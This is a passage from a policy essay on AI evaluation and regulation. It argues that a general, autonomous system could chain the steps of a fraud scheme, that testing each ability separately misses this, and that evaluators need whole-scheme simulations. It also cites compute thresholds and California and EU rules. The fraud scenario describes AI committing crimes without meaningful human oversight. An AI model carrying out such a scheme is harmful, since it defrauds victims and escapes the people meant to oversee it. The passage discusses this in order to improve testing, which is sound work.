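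A fraud might involve finding a software flaw, writing convincing messages, imitating a voice, moving money and hiring a courier. A criminal with a narrow tool for each step would still have to connect the steps and deal with surprises. A general, autonomous system could do that part too, and its owner could run a thousand copies. Testers who examined each ability separately might find nothing that existing tools don't already offer. They would miss this difference, just as tests of single tasks failed to predict how Claudius would run a shop.

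This is a good reason to test generality and autonomy together, but it doesn't require a legal category called AGI. The danger in the example depends on whether a system can complete that kind of scheme, and a system that can't learn from a few examples or follow a video might still do so. A specialised protein-design model could also be dangerous without being general. In 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

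Legislators can deal with the combination directly. California's definition of catastrophic risk already includes serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and the EU's criteria for designating a model include its range of tasks and its autonomy. Testing is the weak point. To find the risk in the example, evaluators would have to have a system attempt the whole scheme in a safe simulation, with the tools and time it would have in real use, and see how far it got without help.
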